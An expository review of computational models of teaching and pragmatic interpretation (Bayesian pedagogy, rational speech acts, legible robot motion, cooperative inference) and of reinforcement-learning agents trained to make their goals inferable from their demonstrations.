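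The best examples also depend on what the learner can perceive. In a 1997 experiment by Avrahami and colleagues, people taught others to sort half-circles by their size and the angle of a line inside them. The teachers avoided examples near the boundary between the categories, the opposite of what the students did with the rectangles. Shafto and colleagues' model predicts this choice once it includes learners who might misjudge sizes and angles, because they could put a borderline example in the wrong category.

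### What the rule misses about human teachers

Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried the rule on a harder problem in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*. They asked 151 people to make ten-bead necklaces in two colours, each of which had to teach three short patterns of beads. For the patterns 000, 11 and 001, the necklace 0000000111 also fits 13 wrong sets of patterns, while 0001100011 fits 46, so the rule favours the first. The rule described people's choices better than random selection from the valid necklaces did.

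People's necklaces were even simpler than the rule's. People tended to lay out the three patterns one after another from the left, as if writing them down. A version of the rule that included this habit fitted their choices best. The habit alone fitted less well, so people also seemed to consider what a learner might wrongly conclude.

Ham and colleagues then gave necklaces to 295 learners, who identified only about one of the three patterns on average. They identified the most patterns from the human-made necklaces, fewer from those chosen by the rule, and the fewest from the random ones. When learners had to make new necklaces with the same patterns, only the human-made examples gave a reliable advantage over random ones. The most likely explanation is that the rule was based on an inaccurate model of the learner. It treated every way of dividing up a necklace as equally natural, while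 the human teachers expected people to read from left to right.

Other teachers may not consider the learner at all. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the teacher sees a learner's route through a network of points worth different amounts. The teacher then reveals one connection that the learner may not know about. A careful teacher works out from the route which connections the learner is missing, while a lazier one reveals a connection between high-value points. Human scores fall into two clusters, which is consistent with some people using each method.

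Most of the language models in the study, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose as the careful teacher would. People taught better after being asked to mark three connections that the learner might not know, but the same request did not reliably improve the models' teaching. A good fit shows that a model's choices resemble those of a teacher who reasons about the learner, but not how the model arrived at them. Shafto and colleagues make a similar reservation about people.

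### Showing compared with doing

The teaching games used points, cards and switches. Ho and colleagues, whose *Showing versus Doing* first appeared in 2016, extended the rule to demonstrations, where the teacher's signal is a whole path through an environment and the hypothesis is a reward function. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. For each reward function under consideration, calculate the value of every action in every state, and build a policy that usually takes the more valuable actions.
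2. List the paths, up to a maximum length, that at least one of these policies has a reasonable chance of producing.
3. For each reward function, calculate the probability that someone simply doing the task would take each path.
4. Use Bayes' rule to calculate what an observer would infer from each path.
5. Raise the probability of the true reward function to the power α, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1 over all the paths.

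The final numbers are the probabilities that someone showing the task would take each path. They can differ from the probabilities for someone just doing the task, even if every path ends at the goal. Ho and colleagues prove this for a small grid with two goals, X and Y, and two equally short routes to each. Someone who was heading for Y but reached X by mistake is more likely to have taken the inner route than the outer one, so the outer route is better evidence that the goal is X, and a teacher showing X should prefer it.

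In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. The "doing" group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The "showing" group's bonus depended on a partner who would see their moves without knowing which goal was right. For each of two goals, the researchers counted how many times out of three people took the more revealing route. The average was 1.82 for the showing group and 1.05 for the doing group. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but the showing group changed direction more often on the way there. The researchers suggest that people swerved to signal that they were heading straight for the goal.

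The second experiment involved 58 people and a grid of coloured tiles. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty, and participants who were showing had to convey which colours were safe to someone who would later play on a different grid. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while those who were showing wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and went back and forth across the borders between safe colours. Those showing revisited a position 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those only doing the task.

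The model predicts this back-and-forth when extra steps carry almost no penalty, because each crossing is another sign that both colours are safe. The two groups won about the same number of points, so the experiment shows what people do when being clear loses them almost nothing. It gives little indication of how much they would give up to be clear. The standard planning model could not match the showing paths even when its behaviour was made more random, so carelessness alone does not explain the wandering.

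Ho and colleagues also fed the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which looks for the reward function that makes the observed behaviour most probable. The algorithm assumes that the demonstrator is simply doing the task, but it recovered the true rewards more accurately from showing than from doing, both with people's paths and with the model's. A teacher can therefore help even a learner that does not account for being taught.

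### Legible and predictable motion

Roboticists have studied a related problem, in which a person working beside a robot needs to know which object the robot is reaching for. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguished two properties that engineers had often treated as one. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if an observer who does not know the goal can quickly infer it.

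Both formulas start from a cost C, such as the length of a path, which the observer expects the robot to keep low. For a movement ξ,

Predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

so the cheapest movement is the most predictable. Legibility depends on the probability that the observer gives to the true goal G* after watching up to time t:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

This is a weighted average over the whole movement. The weight f(t) is larger at the beginning (for instance, T − t for a movement lasting T seconds), so early clues count more than late ones.

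The observer's probability for a goal G, when the hand has moved from its start S to a point Q, is

P(G | ξ from S to Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C[ξ from S to Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

where V_G is the lowest possible cost of reaching G from a given point. The formula measures how much of a detour the movement would be if G were the goal. Suppose two bottles each cost 10 to reach from the start. The hand has used up a cost of 2, and it would now cost 8 more to reach the right-hand bottle and 10 more to reach the left-hand one. The movement so far is no detour for the right-hand bottle and a detour of 2 for the left-hand one. If both were equally likely at first, the observer gives the right-hand bottle a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88.

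Legibility, like pedagogy, depends on what an observer would infer, but it also rewards revealing the goal early. With the weights T − t, a movement that leaves the observer undecided between two objects for the first half and certain for the second has a legibility of 0.625, while one that makes the goal obvious at once scores 1. Shafto and colleagues' rule would rate them equally, since both leave the observer certain by the end. The legibility formula also assumes that each movement ends at one particular goal, so an observer who watches to the end always learns which it is. But watching demonstration 1 to the end does not reveal the goal, because the final arrangement of the blocks satisfies both goals.

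When two objects are close together, the most predictable reach is a straight line, but it could be heading for either. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, report a test of this conflict with 432 people, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot or a human arm. One movement went fairly directly to its target, and the other curved away from the wrong object. People identified the goal sooner and more accurately from the curved movement. It scored 6.75 on average, compared with 5.73 for the more direct movement and 2.5 for random guessing.

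The direct movement matched expectations better for the dot and the human, but not for the robot. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought the robot would reach, each described a different path. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to avoid the other bottle, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. Both formulas depend on knowing the cost function that observers have in mind, and observers may not agree on one for an unfamiliar machine. The distinction remains in use, and *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) adds that motion with an obvious goal can still be unpredictable if the robot jitters or abruptly changes its plan.

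The curved reach is an exaggeration, but a teacher can also be clear without exaggerating. Dragan and Srinivasa's program started from the direct path and adjusted it to increase legibility, which produced the curve away from the wrong object without anyone programming it in. With three objects in a row, the most legible path to the middle one was the direct path, because leaning either way would have suggested one of the other objects. Demonstration 2 in the blocks example also involves no exaggeration, because the teacher just picks up a different block.

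Without a limit, the program could keep increasing its legibility score by bending the path further. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa therefore set a limit β on the path's cost and tested several limits on 297 people. Legibility improved as the limit rose to 40 and then stopped improving. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the movement. They were more confident in their guesses at a limit of 40 than with the direct path or at a limit of 320. With the most extreme curve, people more often suspected that the robot was going for neither object. The formula cannot represent that suspicion because it divides all of the observer's belief among the listed goals.

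## How a pragmatic learner interprets a signal

In the calculations so far, the teacher has done all the extra reasoning, and the learner has interpreted every signal literally. A pragmatic learner does some of this reasoning too, by considering which signal an informative teacher would have chosen if the goal had been different.

The idea comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who wrote in 1975 that he wanted to see talking as "a special case or variety of purposive, indeed rational, behaviour" (quoted in Degen, 2017, *Intro to RSA*). On Grice's account, people expect one another to be truthful, informative, relevant, brief and clear, and these expectations let a listener work out more than the words literally mean.

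Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, give the example of a friend who says, "I ate some of the pizza in the refrigerator." This would still be true if the friend had eaten the whole pizza, but most people would expect to find some left, because a friend who had finished it would have said "all". The friend could add "in fact, I ate all of it" without contradiction, so "not all" is something the listener infers rather than part of what "some" means.

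In the blocks example, demonstration 1 is like "some", because it fits both goals, and demonstration 2 is like "all", because it fits only goal A. A pragmatic learner that sees demonstration 1 leans towards B for the same reason that the friend's listener infers "not all".

### The rational speech act model

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation, now known as the rational speech act (RSA) model. The basic version has three layers (*Practical introduction to RSA*, 2021). A literal listener considers only which meanings would make the words true. A speaker chooses words by predicting how the literal listener would interpret them. A pragmatic listener assumes the words came from this speaker and infers what the speaker meant from that choice of words.

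Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, write the layers as follows, for an utterance u and a meaning m:

L₀(m | u) ∝ l(m, u) × P(m)

S₁(u | m) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(m | u) − C(u)])

L₁(m | u) ∝ S₁(u | m) × P(m)

In the simplest case, l(m, u) is 1 if the utterance is true of the meaning and 0 if it is not. C(u) is the cost of the utterance, which might be higher for a longer sentence. If C(u) is zero for every utterance, the second line reduces to L₀(m | u)^α, the rule Shafto and colleagues use for a pedagogical teacher. The third line is Bayes' rule, with the speaker's choice probabilities as the likelihoods.

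In one of Frank and Goodman's language games, a speaker uses a single word to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. Suppose the word is "blue" and α is 1. The literal listener gives each blue object a probability of 1/2. A speaker who meant the blue circle could identify it with "circle", so they would say "blue" only a third of the time. A speaker who meant the blue square has no word that fits it alone, and would say "blue" half the time. The pragmatic listener therefore gives the blue square a probability of 0.6.

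Frank and Goodman's supplementary materials list 745 participants. Of these, 206 acted as speakers and chose words, while 263 acted as listeners and interpreted them. The other 276 judged which objects stood out, and their answers supplied the model's priors. The model's predictions closely matched the listeners' judgments.

### Reasoning in rounds

The model can be applied to the blocks using a table of the naive teacher's choices, with a row for each demonstration and a column for each goal. The column for A contains 1/2 and 1/2, and the column for B contains 1 and 0. Dividing each row by its total gives the literal learner's beliefs, which after demonstration 1 are 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. Dividing each column of this new table by its total gives the choices of a pedagogical teacher with an α of 1, who shows demonstration 1 only a quarter of the time when the goal is A. Dividing each row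 by its total again gives the pragmatic learner's beliefs, which after demonstration 1 are 1/5 for A and 4/5 for B.

Each further round of dividing columns and then rows adds a layer of reasoning. In round 2, the teacher chooses a demonstration for a learner that expects a pedagogical teacher, and the learner takes this into account.

| Round | Probability that a teacher with goal A gives demonstration 1 | Learner's belief in B after demonstration 1 |
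|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive teacher, literal learner) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 6/7 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/9 |

After k rounds, the learner's remaining belief in A is 1/(2k + 3). This approaches zero, so in the limit demonstration 1 means B and demonstration 2 means A. But the learner's belief in B does not reach 99% until round 49.

### Where the reasoning leads

*Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) works through a table with the same pattern, but starts with a record of which signals fit which goals instead of the naive teacher's probabilities. A learner that starts this way gives B a probability of 1/2 after demonstration 1, then 3/4, then 5/6, and reaches the same final result.

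The alternating divisions are a known procedure called Sinkhorn iteration, and Yang and colleagues use this connection to prove when it leads to perfect communication. They consider tables with as many signals as goals, and assume that all goals are equally likely at first. The numbers converge if every goal can be matched with a different signal that fits it. Communication becomes perfect in the limit if and only if there is exactly one such matching. The blocks example has only one, because goal B needs demonstration 1, which leaves demonstration 2 for goal A.

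*Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (Wang, Paranamana and Shafto, 2018) extends the proof of convergence to tables of any shape, as long as every signal fits some goal and every goal has some signal. But convergence does not guarantee success. In one of the paper's examples, signal 1 fits goals X and Y, signal 2 fits Y and Z, and signal 3 fits Z and X. There are two ways to match each signal to a different goal, and neither is better. However long the reasoning continues, the learner assigns probability 1/2 to each of the two goals that fit the signal. Teacher and learner would need a convention, such as "each signal means the first goal on its list", and reasoning about each other does not give them one.

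The teacher and learner may start from slightly different tables. Wang and colleagues show that small changes to the starting table produce small changes in the result. In the three-goal example, raising one entry from 1 to 1.5 moves its final value from 0.50 to about 0.53. Raising an entry from 0 to 0.5, which makes a signal fit a goal it previously ruled out, has a larger effect, and that entry ends at about 0.15.

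*A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extends the results to goals with unequal priors. Most models of pedagogy and pragmatism stop after one or two steps. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that stopping early makes the models more sensitive to mistakes about the other party than running the process to its end.

The results also depend on α. In the blocks example, with an α of 2, the learner's belief in B reaches 0.91 after one round and 0.99 after two. With an α of 1/2, it never rises above 3/4, because the teacher's choices remain too random to support a stronger conclusion. Zaslavsky and colleagues proved that another round of reasoning does not always improve communication, contrary to what researchers had widely assumed. The listener's step never makes communication less effective on average, but the speaker's step can, because the procedure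 balances being informative against choosing utterances more randomly, which Zaslavsky and colleagues treat as less effort.

People seem to stop after a few rounds of reasoning. Zaslavsky and colleagues tested the model on an earlier experiment with three faces, one with only a moustache, one with glasses and a moustache, and one with glasses and a hat. Someone who says "glasses" probably means the face with glasses and a moustache, since "hat" would have identified the other one. The model matched people's answers best after one round with an α of 0.9, with a correlation of 0.98. For other values of α, the match generally improved over the first few rounds and then got worse. The limit is therefore a better guide to what cooperation could achieve than to how people reason.

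### Four pairings of teacher and learner

Yang and colleagues measure success with the *transmission index*, the average probability that the learner assigns to the true goal. The table below shows it for the blocks after one round of reasoning, with an α of 1 and both goals equally likely.

| Teacher | Learner | When the goal is A | When the goal is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Literal | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
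| Naive | Pragmatic | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Pedagogical | Literal | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Pedagogical | Pragmatic | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A pedagogical teacher helps more than a pragmatic learner does, and using both works best. The teacher can improve its signal only when the goal is A, because goal B leaves it no choice of demonstration. The learner's pragmatism helps only when the goal is B, and it slightly hurts when the goal is A and the teacher gives demonstration 1 anyway.

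Pragmatism does not change the learner's best guess in this example. Literal and pragmatic learners both find B more probable after demonstration 1 and A more probable after demonstration 2, so they are right equally often if they always choose the more probable goal. The pragmatic learner is more confident in its guess. With a naive teacher it is too confident, because the correct probability of B after demonstration 1 is 2/3.

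A stronger prior can change the learner's guess. Suppose the learner gives A a prior probability of 0.7, and the teacher knows this. After demonstration 1, the literal learner still slightly favours A, with probability 0.54, while the pragmatic learner favours B, with probability 0.55.

### Planning over an observer's beliefs

A demonstrator often wants to finish a task as well as explain it. Someone showing a child how to tie a shoe wants both to get the shoe tied and to help the child learn. Ho and colleagues call planning to finish the task *instrumental* and planning to explain it *belief-directed*. Their 2016 model listed whole paths and gave more weight to the more revealing ones. Their 2020 model plans jointly over the states of the world and of an observer's beliefs.

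In the blocks example, reaching for the green block moves the gripper and raises a literal observer's belief in A from 1/2 to 1. Reaching for the blue block lowers that belief to 1/3. A belief-directed demonstrator predicts how each action will affect both the environment and the observer's belief, and chooses the plan with the best combined value. It can therefore give up some reward to make its goal clearer, or accept some ambiguity when being clearer would lose too much reward.

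A pragmatic observer reverses this process. When it sees a demonstration D, it simultaneously updates its beliefs about how the world works (W), what the demonstrator wants to achieve in it (G_I), and what the demonstrator wants the observer to believe (G_B).

new belief in (W, G_I, G_B) ∝ P(D | W, O_L, G_I, G_B) × old belief in (W, G_I, G_B)

O_L is the literal observer that the demonstrator is assumed to have in mind. Ho and colleagues mostly stop at this layer, although the same method could produce demonstrators who plan for pragmatic observers, and so on.

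In the coloured-tile game from *Showing versus Doing*, adding the observer's beliefs to the model greatly improved its fit for people who were showing which colours were safe, but did not reliably improve it for people who were just doing the task.

### Do people learn more when they know someone is showing them?

Ho and colleagues then tested whether human observers could learn from these demonstrations. They used all 464, eight from each of the 58 people who had played the game. Observers judged whether each colour was safe or dangerous and said how confident they were. The researchers told some observers that the demonstrator was deliberately communicating and told the rest nothing about this.

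In a logistic regression, Ho and colleagues found that the odds of a correct answer were 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been showing, and 1.14 times as high when observers knew that the demonstrator was communicating. An observer who would otherwise be right 75% of the time would be right about 82% of the time in the first case and about 77% in the second.

The researchers found no sign that the information helped more with one kind of demonstration than the other. Such an interaction would have been strong evidence for pragmatic learning, because a learner who reads extra meaning into a demonstration should benefit most when the demonstrator intended that meaning. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate interaction.

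Telling observers that the demonstrator was communicating raised their confidence about as much as giving them a better demonstration did, even though it improved their accuracy much less. The pragmatic learner in the blocks example also gains more confidence than accuracy.

The second pair of experiments was about cause and effect. Eighty people crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing 10 points whenever they landed on a red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry them over the next tile. The jumpers worked three times in four on some rounds (strong) and one time in four on others (weak). All the players knew which kind they had, and 41 also had to convey it to a partner.

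Players who were demonstrating used the jumpers more often, which gave an observer more outcomes to count. They were also more willing to jump where they might land on a red tile. An observer who only counts how often the jumpers work learns no more from a risky jump than from a safe one, but an observer who reasons about intentions can infer that the jumper is probably strong, because a sensible player would rarely take the risk with a weak one. Ho and colleagues' model predicted the extra risky jumps only when the demonstrator expected the observer to reason about intentions.

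The researchers then recruited 320 observers to watch these players and judge whether the jumpers were strong or weak. The odds of a correct answer were about 2.3 times as high when the player had been showing. Telling observers that the player was trying to communicate did not affect their accuracy. Their confidence did not depend on whether the player was showing or on what they had been told. Ho and colleagues suggest that observers had less to infer because they were choosing between two possibilities rather than among eight combinations of colours. Observers who were told nothing may also have guessed what the players were doing from their odd behaviour, in which case both groups were reasoning pragmatically.

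*Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* found a similar imbalance in a task without demonstrations. Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to place keys on trays in a maze so that someone else could tell which door each key opened. A model that placed keys only for convenience correlated poorly with their choices (0.32), while one that also considered what the other person would infer correlated at 0.95. For the 50 people who interpreted the placements, the literal model did almost as well as the pragmatic one, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.95.

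The difference is clearest in single cases, such as a maze where a key lay in a central tray, equally far from both doors. The literal model gave each door a probability of 1/2, but people favoured door 2, presumably because a helpful designer would have put the key for door 1 in one of the trays on the left. As in the teaching games of Shafto and colleagues, there is stronger evidence that people choose informative signals than that they interpret signals as chosen to inform.

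Some of the larger effects have been found in children. Ho and colleagues applied their model to a 2012 experiment by Lucas Butler and Ellen Markman, in which an adult tidying a table put a wooden block on some paper clips, which stuck to it. The adult either appeared to drop the block and said "Oops!", placed it there deliberately without comment, or told the child "Look, watch this" before placing it. The children then played with similar blocks that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds tried hardest to pick up paper clips after "Look, watch this", and they tried no harder after the silent deliberate action than after the accident.

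In the model, a child who thinks the adult is only tidying has no explanation for the block ending up on the paper clips, whether or not the adult meant to put it there. A child who thinks the adult is communicating can explain it as an attempt to show that the block is magnetic, which strengthens the evidence from the clips themselves. Ho and colleagues built this account after the results were known, so it shows only that pragmatic reasoning could produce the pattern. They also assume that the child recognises when the adult is communicating.

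### How a learner can tell that an action is meant to communicate

Many demonstrations come without an announcement like "Look, watch this," but inefficiency may be a clue. If someone repeats a movement that achieves nothing, an observer may conclude that it is for their benefit. In *Communicating through Acting*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Amanda Royka and colleagues, which found that people are more likely to see repetitive actions as communicative when no practical goal easily explains them.

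Ho and colleagues included this uncertainty in one version of their observer, which had to infer both whether the demonstrator was communicating and what the demonstrator knew. In both the coloured-tile and the jumper games, it rated people who were showing as more likely to be communicating than people who were just doing the task. The detours that carried the information also helped to reveal that the demonstrator was trying to convey it.

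Gong and colleagues tested whether the most pointless actions seem the most communicative, as they should if inefficiency is the only clue. They used one-second videos of 30 everyday actions, such as drinking from a mug. An actress made the same movement with the object in her hand, with the object untouched on the table within her reach, or with no object. Thirty students rated how communicative each video was from 1 to 7 and described what she was doing.

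| Where the object was | Average rating | Students who identified the action |
|---|---|---|
| In her hand | 4.23 | 98% |
| On the table | 5.29 | 85% |
| Absent | 3.87 | 42% |

The action seemed most communicative when students recognised its purpose but saw that the action was not achieving it. When the actress held the mug, she might have just been thirsty, and without a mug, many students could not tell what the movement was for. The students decided for themselves what "communicative" meant, and the actress always faced them, so the ratings may not apply to a demonstrator who is actually completing a task.

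Neither demonstration in the blocks example offers this kind of clue, since both are ordinary ways to put blue beside green. The learner would need some other reason to believe that the teacher chose the demonstration to inform them.

The teacher's knowledge and intentions can provide such a reason. In *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, Bohn and Frank report online experiments in which a cartoon animal stood between two tables. One held an unfamiliar object, and the other held an identical object plus a different one. The animal turned to the table with two objects and asked for one of them. If it had wanted the object on both tables, it could have made this clear by turning to the other table. People chose the different object between 77% and 81% of the time, whether the animal named it, pointed, or only looked.

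This preference depended on the animal having a choice. When a barrier hid the second table, or its object appeared only after the request, people chose at about chance (51% and 45%). The preference was also weaker when the animal had not acted intentionally (53% to 64%) than when it had (74% to 80%).

These results show that people consider what else a speaker could have done, but the literal learner defined for the blocks does this too. The two tables have the same structure as the two demonstrations, because one wish leaves the animal two options and the other leaves it only one. If people choose in proportion to their beliefs, a literal learner would pick the different object 2/3 of the time and a pragmatic learner 4/5 of the time, and both would fall to 1/2 when there is a barrier. In the barrier experiment, people who saw the ordinary version without a barrier chose the different object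 67% of the time, as a literal learner would. In the other experiments, the results without a barrier were mostly closer to the pragmatic prediction.

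## Training goal-conditioned agents to teach and to interpret

In the cognitive models, a pragmatic learner needs a description of which signals the teacher could have chosen and how strongly the teacher favours informative ones. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues replaced this description with an *own-goal inference reward*, an extra reward that an agent receives for inferring its own goal from its own behaviour. This reward turns a naive teacher into a pedagogical one and a literal learner into a pragmatic one.

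Their main environment simulates two robot arms and three coloured blocks. A goal specifies which blocks should be close together and which should be on top of which. 35 such arrangements are physically possible. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each pair of blocks in the required relation, up to 3.

### The two phases of training

In phase 1, the teacher trains alone. It starts with a single goal and repeats four steps:

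1. Pick a goal at random from the current list.
2. Try to reach it, and record the trajectory and the goal actually achieved.
3. If the attempt succeeded, apply Bayesian goal inference to the trajectory. If the inferred goal is the one the teacher was pursuing, add a reward of 1.
4. Store the trajectory, add any newly achieved goal to the list, and update the policy.

A naive teacher skips step 3. Otherwise the two kinds of teacher train in the same way.

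In phase 2, only the learner trains:

1. The teacher picks a goal at random from those the learner has already reached, and demonstrates it.
2. The learner guesses the goal by Bayesian goal inference, using its own policy.
3. The teacher tells the learner whether the guess was right. If it was, the learner stores the demonstration, and if not, it discards it.
4. The learner practises the goal it guessed, even if the guess was wrong.
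5. If a pragmatic learner reaches that goal, it tries to infer the goal from its own trajectory, and adds a reward of 1 if it succeeds.
6. The learner stores its trajectory and updates its policy from both its demonstrations and its own experience.

A learner that guesses wrong therefore loses a demonstration but still gets to practise. The feedback also determines which demonstrations the learner keeps. In the blocks example, a literal learner guesses B ("all three together") whenever it sees demonstration 1. If a naive teacher was pursuing A ("blue beside green"), the learner discards the demonstration. It keeps only copies of demonstration 2 as examples of A, so its stored examples are unambiguous even though the teacher's were not. However, half of the teacher's demonstrations of A are wasted.

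### How the agents learn

Both agents use *soft actor-critic*, which *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes as an algorithm that maximises reward while encouraging random behaviour. One neural network, the actor, is the policy, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. The randomness helps the agent explore. It also helps with goal inference, because a policy that always took the same action in a given situation would assign zero probability to any demonstration that differed even slightly from what it would do.

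Soft actor-critic can learn from behaviour that the current policy did not produce, including demonstrations and old trajectories. It can therefore use *hindsight relabelling*, which lets an agent learn something from failed attempts. If the agent tries to build a stack but leaves the blocks side by side, it stores the attempt a second time as a successful example of putting them side by side. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) justifies this on the grounds that the physics does not depend on the goal, which is also why the transition probabilities cancelled. The agent must also recalculate the reward for the substituted goal, a step that *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) spells out. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues used a 4:1 ratio of relabelled to ordinary experience.

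Relabelling does not reduce ambiguity. If an agent performs demonstration 1 while pursuing goal A, relabelling can turn the same movement into an example of goal B, and the policies for the two goals may then become more similar.

The policy comes from GANGSTR, an agent that Akakzia, Serris and colleagues built to stack up to five blocks (*Help Me Explore*, 2022). This policy is a *graph network*, with one node for each block and a connection between every pair. A small network computes a message for each connection, and a second one combines the messages that arrive at each block. The policy then adds up the results for all the blocks and uses the sum to choose how to move the gripper. Because the same two networks process every block, what the agent learns about moving the blue block to the green one also applies to moving the red block there.

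The learner learns from demonstrations using a modified version of SQIL (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019). In the original, every step of a demonstration gets a reward of 1 and each of the learner's own steps gets 0. Half of the data in each update comes from demonstrations. The critic learns to assign high values to the demonstrated actions, and then to actions that lead back to the demonstrated states. This gives the learner an incentive to return after straying from the demonstrations, which behaviour cloning does not.

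If the learner received a reward of 0 for all of its own experience, it would not benefit from reaching one of the 35 goals by itself. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues therefore let it keep the environment's reward of up to 3 and raised the reward for demonstrations to 4. If a pragmatic learner's own-goal reward of 1 is added to a step that already earns 3, that step earns as much as a demonstrated one.

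### Goal probabilities for continuous actions

Bayesian goal inference multiplies the probabilities of the observed actions under each goal. The blocks example had only two possible first moves, but a gripper's velocity can take any value within a range, so the probability of any exact value is zero. The standard solution is to multiply *probability densities*, which measure how concentrated each distribution is around the observed value.

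The policy gives a normal distribution for each of the four numbers that make up an action. Soft actor-critic usually also squashes the sampled value u into the range from −1 to 1 by taking a = tanh(u). According to *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), the log density of the final action is then

log π(a | s, g) = log μ(u | s, g) − Σ log(1 − tanh²(uᵢ))

where μ is the normal density before squashing. (The goal g is an addition here, because the original formula is for a single task.) The sum on the right depends on the action but not on the goal. It therefore cancels when the agent compares goals, just as the transition probabilities did.

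However, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues describe using the *cumulative distribution function* instead of the density in their appendix. They explain it as the "probability of observing a value", but it is the probability of observing that value or anything lower. This choice can change which goal seems more likely. Suppose the policy's average action is 0.5 for goal X and −0.5 for goal Y, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both, and the observed action is 0.5. If the goals are equally likely beforehand, X has a probability of 0.88 using the density but only 0.34 using the cumulative function, because almost all of Y's distribution lies below 0.5, compared with half of X's.

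The error can shrink over a longer trajectory. If the next action is −0.5 and the two averages have swapped places, the cumulative function gives X a probability of 0.92 after both steps. A rival goal loses more when its average is too high than it gains when its average is too low, so the right goal tends to end up most probable if the differences go both ways. Good inference results would therefore not show which calculation the program used. The description may also be shorthand for a sound method, which takes the difference between the cumulative function just above and just below the observed value. That difference is almost exactly proportional to the density.

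### What the extra reward does

In the blocks example, a teacher pursuing A at first gives each demonstration half the time. After demonstration 1, it infers from its own trajectory that the most probable goal is B, so it earns no extra reward. After demonstration 2, it infers A and earns an extra reward of 1. Both demonstrations achieve A, so the extra reward makes the teacher favour demonstration 2. A teacher pursuing B gives demonstration 1 as before and always earns the extra reward.

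The less often the agent uses demonstration 1 for A, the more strongly that demonstration suggests B. The last column of the table shows the *mutual information* between the goal and the demonstration, which is how much the demonstration reveals about the goal on average. With two equally likely goals, the maximum is 1 bit.

| Probability of demonstration 1 when the goal is A | Inferred probability of B after demonstration 1 | Information about the goal (bits) |
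|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.97 |

Soft actor-critic would settle on roughly the values in the last row. It chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the expected reward and α is the weight on randomness, set to 0.2 in these experiments. If the two demonstrations are otherwise equally rewarding, and delay does not reduce the extra reward, the agent is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely to choose demonstration 2.

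Only successful trajectories can earn the extra reward, so the agent gains nothing by signalling a goal it does not reach. It may still accept a slower route. If demonstration 2 reduced the ordinary reward by more than 1, the agent would return to the ambiguous demonstration, much like the teacher in the earlier examples where effort was penalized. When the routes are equally good, even a small extra reward can determine the agent's choice, which may be why changing the size of that reward did not affect performance.

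### Rewarding behaviour that reveals the goal

Other researchers have rewarded this kind of information directly. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, trained simulated robots without any task reward. At the start of each episode, the agent receives a random label z, called a skill. A second network, the discriminator, tries to identify the label from the states that the agent visits, and the agent's reward is

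log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q is the discriminator's probability for the correct label and p is the label's prior probability. With two equally likely labels, a state that reveals the label completely earns log 2, or about 0.69, and a state that reveals nothing earns 0. The simulated robots learned to run, hop and do backflips, because different movements took them to different states.

The own-goal reward also favours distinguishable behaviour, but it requires the agent to achieve a goal that has a meaning outside training. It also depends on different evidence. Eysenbach and colleagues used states rather than actions because an observer cannot tell how hard a robot is gripping a cup if the cup does not move. Their objective penalises information that actions reveal beyond what states reveal. Bayesian goal inference relies on that information because it uses the probability of each action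 given the state.

An agent could therefore earn the own-goal reward through differences that nobody else would notice. Suppose its policies for two goals follow nearly the same path, but one moves the gripper slightly faster, by half a standard deviation at each of 40 steps. Those differences add up to average log odds of 5, or about 150 to 1 in favour of the right goal. The agent would recover its own goal easily, while a person would see no difference between the two demonstrations. Eysenbach and colleagues likewise warn that a slight difference in states can make two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully different. They counter this by also rewarding randomness, which masks small differences and pushes the skills further apart. Soft actor-critic also rewards randomness, so it should have some of this effect on the teacher and learner.

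The closest match to the own-goal reward comes from Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*. Their agent, Alice, knows the goal and maximises

expected reward + β × I(A; G | S)

where I(A; G | S) is the information that her actions reveal about the goal, given the state. A positive β rewards Alice for revealing the goal, and a negative β rewards her for hiding it. She needs no model of the observer. In a five-by-five grid with goals in the top two corners, a positive β led her to turn towards the right corner at once. With a negative β, she went straight up for as long as she could without lengthening her route.

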